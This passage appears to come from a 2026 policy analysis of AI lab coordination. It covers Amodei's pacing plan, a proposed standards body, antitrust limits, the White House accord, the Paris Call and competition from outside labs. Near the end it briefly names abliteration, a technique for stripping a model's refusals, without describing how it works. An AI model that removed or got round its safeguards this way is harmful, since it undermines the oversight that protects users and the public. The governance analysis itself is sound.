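Amodei made a more definite proposal on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), his plan has three parts. First, each leading lab would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, with offices, badges and company laptops. Second, with help from the US and other democratic governments, the labs would agree on common safety standards and limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked. Third, democratic countries would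 seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first part immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators like these would make it harder for a lab to race in secret, the main threat to pacing in the two-firm model. A lab could still withdraw, but it would have to send the evaluators away, and its rivals would probably notice.

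The other two parts need more than one signatory, and the replies were less specific. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) quotes several of them. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected industry-wide coordination and said each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. President Trump called the safety concerns a hoax, according to Business Today.

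Meta's absence would be especially awkward, because if it kept its usual pace while the others slowed down, it could catch up with them or extend any lead it had. But there was no slowdown for Meta to stay out of, because even the leaders who praised the plan hadn't agreed on a limit.

### A standards body for three labs

Three days after the essay appeared, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Hassabis had proposed a similar body in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves.

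By 24 September the three companies were planning to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A fuller account, in Chinese, by 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four planned tasks:

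- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- setting out how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors.

The labs hadn't decided whether the body would run tests itself. The US Commerce Department already has a centre that tests advanced models, but some people involved thought it had too few resources.

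The companies first wanted a body that included the government. The White House drafted an order to create one, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three labs to agree among themselves before it acted further. The government-backed proposal had failed to bring in the whole industry, so the three labs, which still wanted common standards, began to form a bloc.

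The comparison with FINRA is weak without government involvement. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business. An AI lab that left a private standards body could keep selling its models. It would lose more by leaving if large customers or insurers required audits by accredited firms, but no such audits have been available yet.

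### Competition law

Rivals who agree to develop AI more slowly may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main competition law in the United States, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between rivals to fix prices or limit output as illegal without asking whether it did any good. They are more lenient towards shared technical standards, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

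A good motive is usually a weak defence in US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a national engineering society's ban on price competition among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and a group of competitors can't decide otherwise.

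Anthropic proposed a limited waiver that would let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust rules. Business Today reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, revealed the proposal but said the three companies didn't need a waiver to work together on safety. Altman also said OpenAI didn't have to wait for an antitrust exemption.

Whether Lehane is right probably depends on what the companies agree to do. If three labs adopt the same test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the agreement looks like a technical standard. If they agree that none of them will train a larger model until June, it looks much more like a limit on output. Lehane's claim is plausible for common tests, but doubtful for the limits on speed that Amodei wants. The companies can avoid the problem by acting separately, as Anthropic did when it invited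 evaluators in on its own, but a company that slows down separately can't be sure that its rivals will too.

Antitrust law exists because an agreement that suits all the sellers can cost buyers more than the sellers gain, as the full cartel of three firms did. A slowdown could also let labs delay spending on new models while charging more for the old ones. A waiver that covered safety tests and limits on dangerous training, but not prices or customers, would reduce this risk. Someone outside the labs would still have to check that a limit had a safety purpose.

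### Would common standards protect the leaders?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, objected to the three labs' plan. He suggested that the leading labs could use it to entrench their position, and The Straits Times reported that he compared it to a cartel. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) also describes the fear that the body would push out smaller rivals.

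Common standards could have this effect even if they applied equally to everyone. If testing and auditing a new model costs $20 million, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a lab that earns $20 billion, but 10% for a lab that earns $200 million. The large lab might happily support such a standard if it kept a few competitors out of the market.

The labs have answered this only in general terms. Altman has defended coordination on safety, and 李 reported that in mid-September he named a monopoly over AI and losing control of it as the technology's two worst possible outcomes. The planned scope of the standards body is a better answer to the worry about costs, because Meta and many open-source developers would probably be exempt from the first round of evaluations and would have to meet the standards only if their models became advanced enough.

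But this doesn't address Gomez's complaint about power. The body would decide which models count as advanced enough, and a developer exempt from the first round might have no say in that decision. If its models later qualified, it would have to meet standards written by the companies it was trying to catch up with. The labs hadn't decided who could join. Letting any developer join and vote would make the plan much less like an alliance that gains by keeping a fourth lab out, though it could also let developers who dislike the standards weaken them.

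Gomez doesn't object to every agreement, since Cohere signed one in Paris two months later.

### The White House accord

Trump dismissed the idea of slowing down, but on 29 September he announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, and executives from the software company Palantir attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

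Each company that signed promised four layers of oversight:

1. It monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and testing method, which gives auditors who want to be hired again a reason to be lenient. The accord also doesn't limit how powerful a model can be or how quickly a company can develop one.

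The government has followed it up through its AI task force, which adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force met the companies and announced a timetable (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and to announce by then how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day.

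The same six companies that had signed in September attended this meeting, although the White House now listed SpaceX instead of xAI. So no company had left in the first two months, but these dates hadn't arrived yet, and staying had required very little of them.

A company that left would pay no fine, but it might lose favour with the administration, and it would lose its place in the regular meetings where members are supposed to develop industry standards. The accord allows for the possibility that its measures will become law, so a company that expects regulation anyway has a reason to stay and help write it.

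### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

On 9 November, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the text and lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. It also lists nine countries, including France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts ten companies, adding Japan's Sakana AI, but only six countries. Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone may have signed later, as the declaration remained open to new endorsements.

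The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, though the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The developers that signed promised to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of. They also promised to have ways of shutting their models down, including during training and internal use. They made a weaker promise on outside testing, which they will support only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

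The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and the signatories set no common limits on risk. The text mentions oversight by national authorities, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. As with the Seoul commitments, a company that left would risk little more than some embarrassment.

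A month later, executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon went to Buckingham Palace for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, an initiative of King Charles. One principle is that those who develop and deploy AI should share proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms. The agreement brought together several companies that had stayed out of one or both of the other two. But The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles aren't intended to shape future regulation. The British government separately wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing".

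OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed only the White House accord, while Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere signed only the Paris Call. Unlike the parties in a coalition structure, developers can sign any number of these agreements, because no agreement requires its members to act jointly towards outsiders. Calling the two sets of signatories rival blocs would therefore be misleading.

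### Outsiders who could catch up

A slowdown among American labs would give Chinese developers time to catch up. How much time depends on how far behind they are and how much the leaders slow down. Suppose an outsider trails by $L$ months of the leaders' normal progress. If the leaders slow to a fraction $g$ of their normal speed, and the outsider advances at a fraction $h$ of it, the outsider catches up after

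$$\frac{L}{h-g}$$

months, as long as $h$ is greater than $g$.

Suppose the leaders are six months ahead of an outsider. If they go at half speed and the outsider goes at full speed, their lead lasts a year. If they slow only to 80%, it lasts two and a half years. It lasts just as long if they go at half speed but something limits the outsider to 70%. Amodei supports export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips, which could have that effect. But the controls may make China less willing to join an agreement later.

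If China agreed to slow down equally, the US lead wouldn't shrink. Amodei describes three kinds of agreement that the United States might reach with its adversaries, from the easiest to the hardest. They could ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. Or they could set a "speed limit" on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

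Under the easiest of these agreements, countries give up something they have little use for. The hardest would have them give up something that might win them the race, and compliance would be difficult to check. Missiles are large and easy to count, but a lab could hide how much of its research its AI was doing. The evaluators that Anthropic is inviting in could report on this, but a rival government is unlikely to let foreigners work inside its most important laboratory.

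Open-weight developers publish the numbers that define a trained model, so anyone can run or alter it. A slowdown would still work on their future models, but they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. In the Paris Call, developers promise to be able to shut down only those models "within their control". They also acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but don't promise to stop publishing models that people could alter this way. This wording may help explain why Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which both publish open-weight models, could sign.

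### Does a wider agreement have weaker duties?

The table compares the agreements between companies with the commitment that Anthropic and OpenAI made separately to give evaluators access. It leaves out the employees' statement and the Dumfries House Principles because they set no definite duties for companies.

| Commitment | Members | Strictest duty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | About 100, including non-companies | Taking part | Nobody |
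| Seoul commitments | 16 at the start | Not developing or deploying a model above the company's own risk limit | The company itself |
| Paris Call | 9 or 10 companies | Disclosing risks and being able to shut models down | Not settled |
| White House accord | 6 | Having an outsider audit its controls | An auditor the company picks |
| Frontier Model Forum | 4 at the start | Sharing safety research and information | Nobody |
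| Evaluators with employee-like access | 2 | Letting outsiders monitor its work continuously | The evaluators |

Agreements with more members have usually imposed weaker duties, but there are exceptions. The Seoul commitments, which many companies joined, impose a strict duty as written, although companies can set their own limits. The Frontier Model Forum began with only four members and required little of them. The two companies with the most demanding duty accepted it after a series of alarming incidents with AI agents, so the timing may explain its strictness as much as the small number of companies does.

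The events of September give stronger evidence because the same companies responded to two proposals within a few weeks. Zuckerberg and Huang opposed a new regulator that would have included the government, but both signed the White House accord, which let each company choose its own auditor. They seem to have joined because the accord's duties were weaker, much as Barrett found that environmental treaties attract many members when they achieve little. They may also have signed because the president asked them in person, and refusing could have hurt a company that needs permission to export chips or build data centres.
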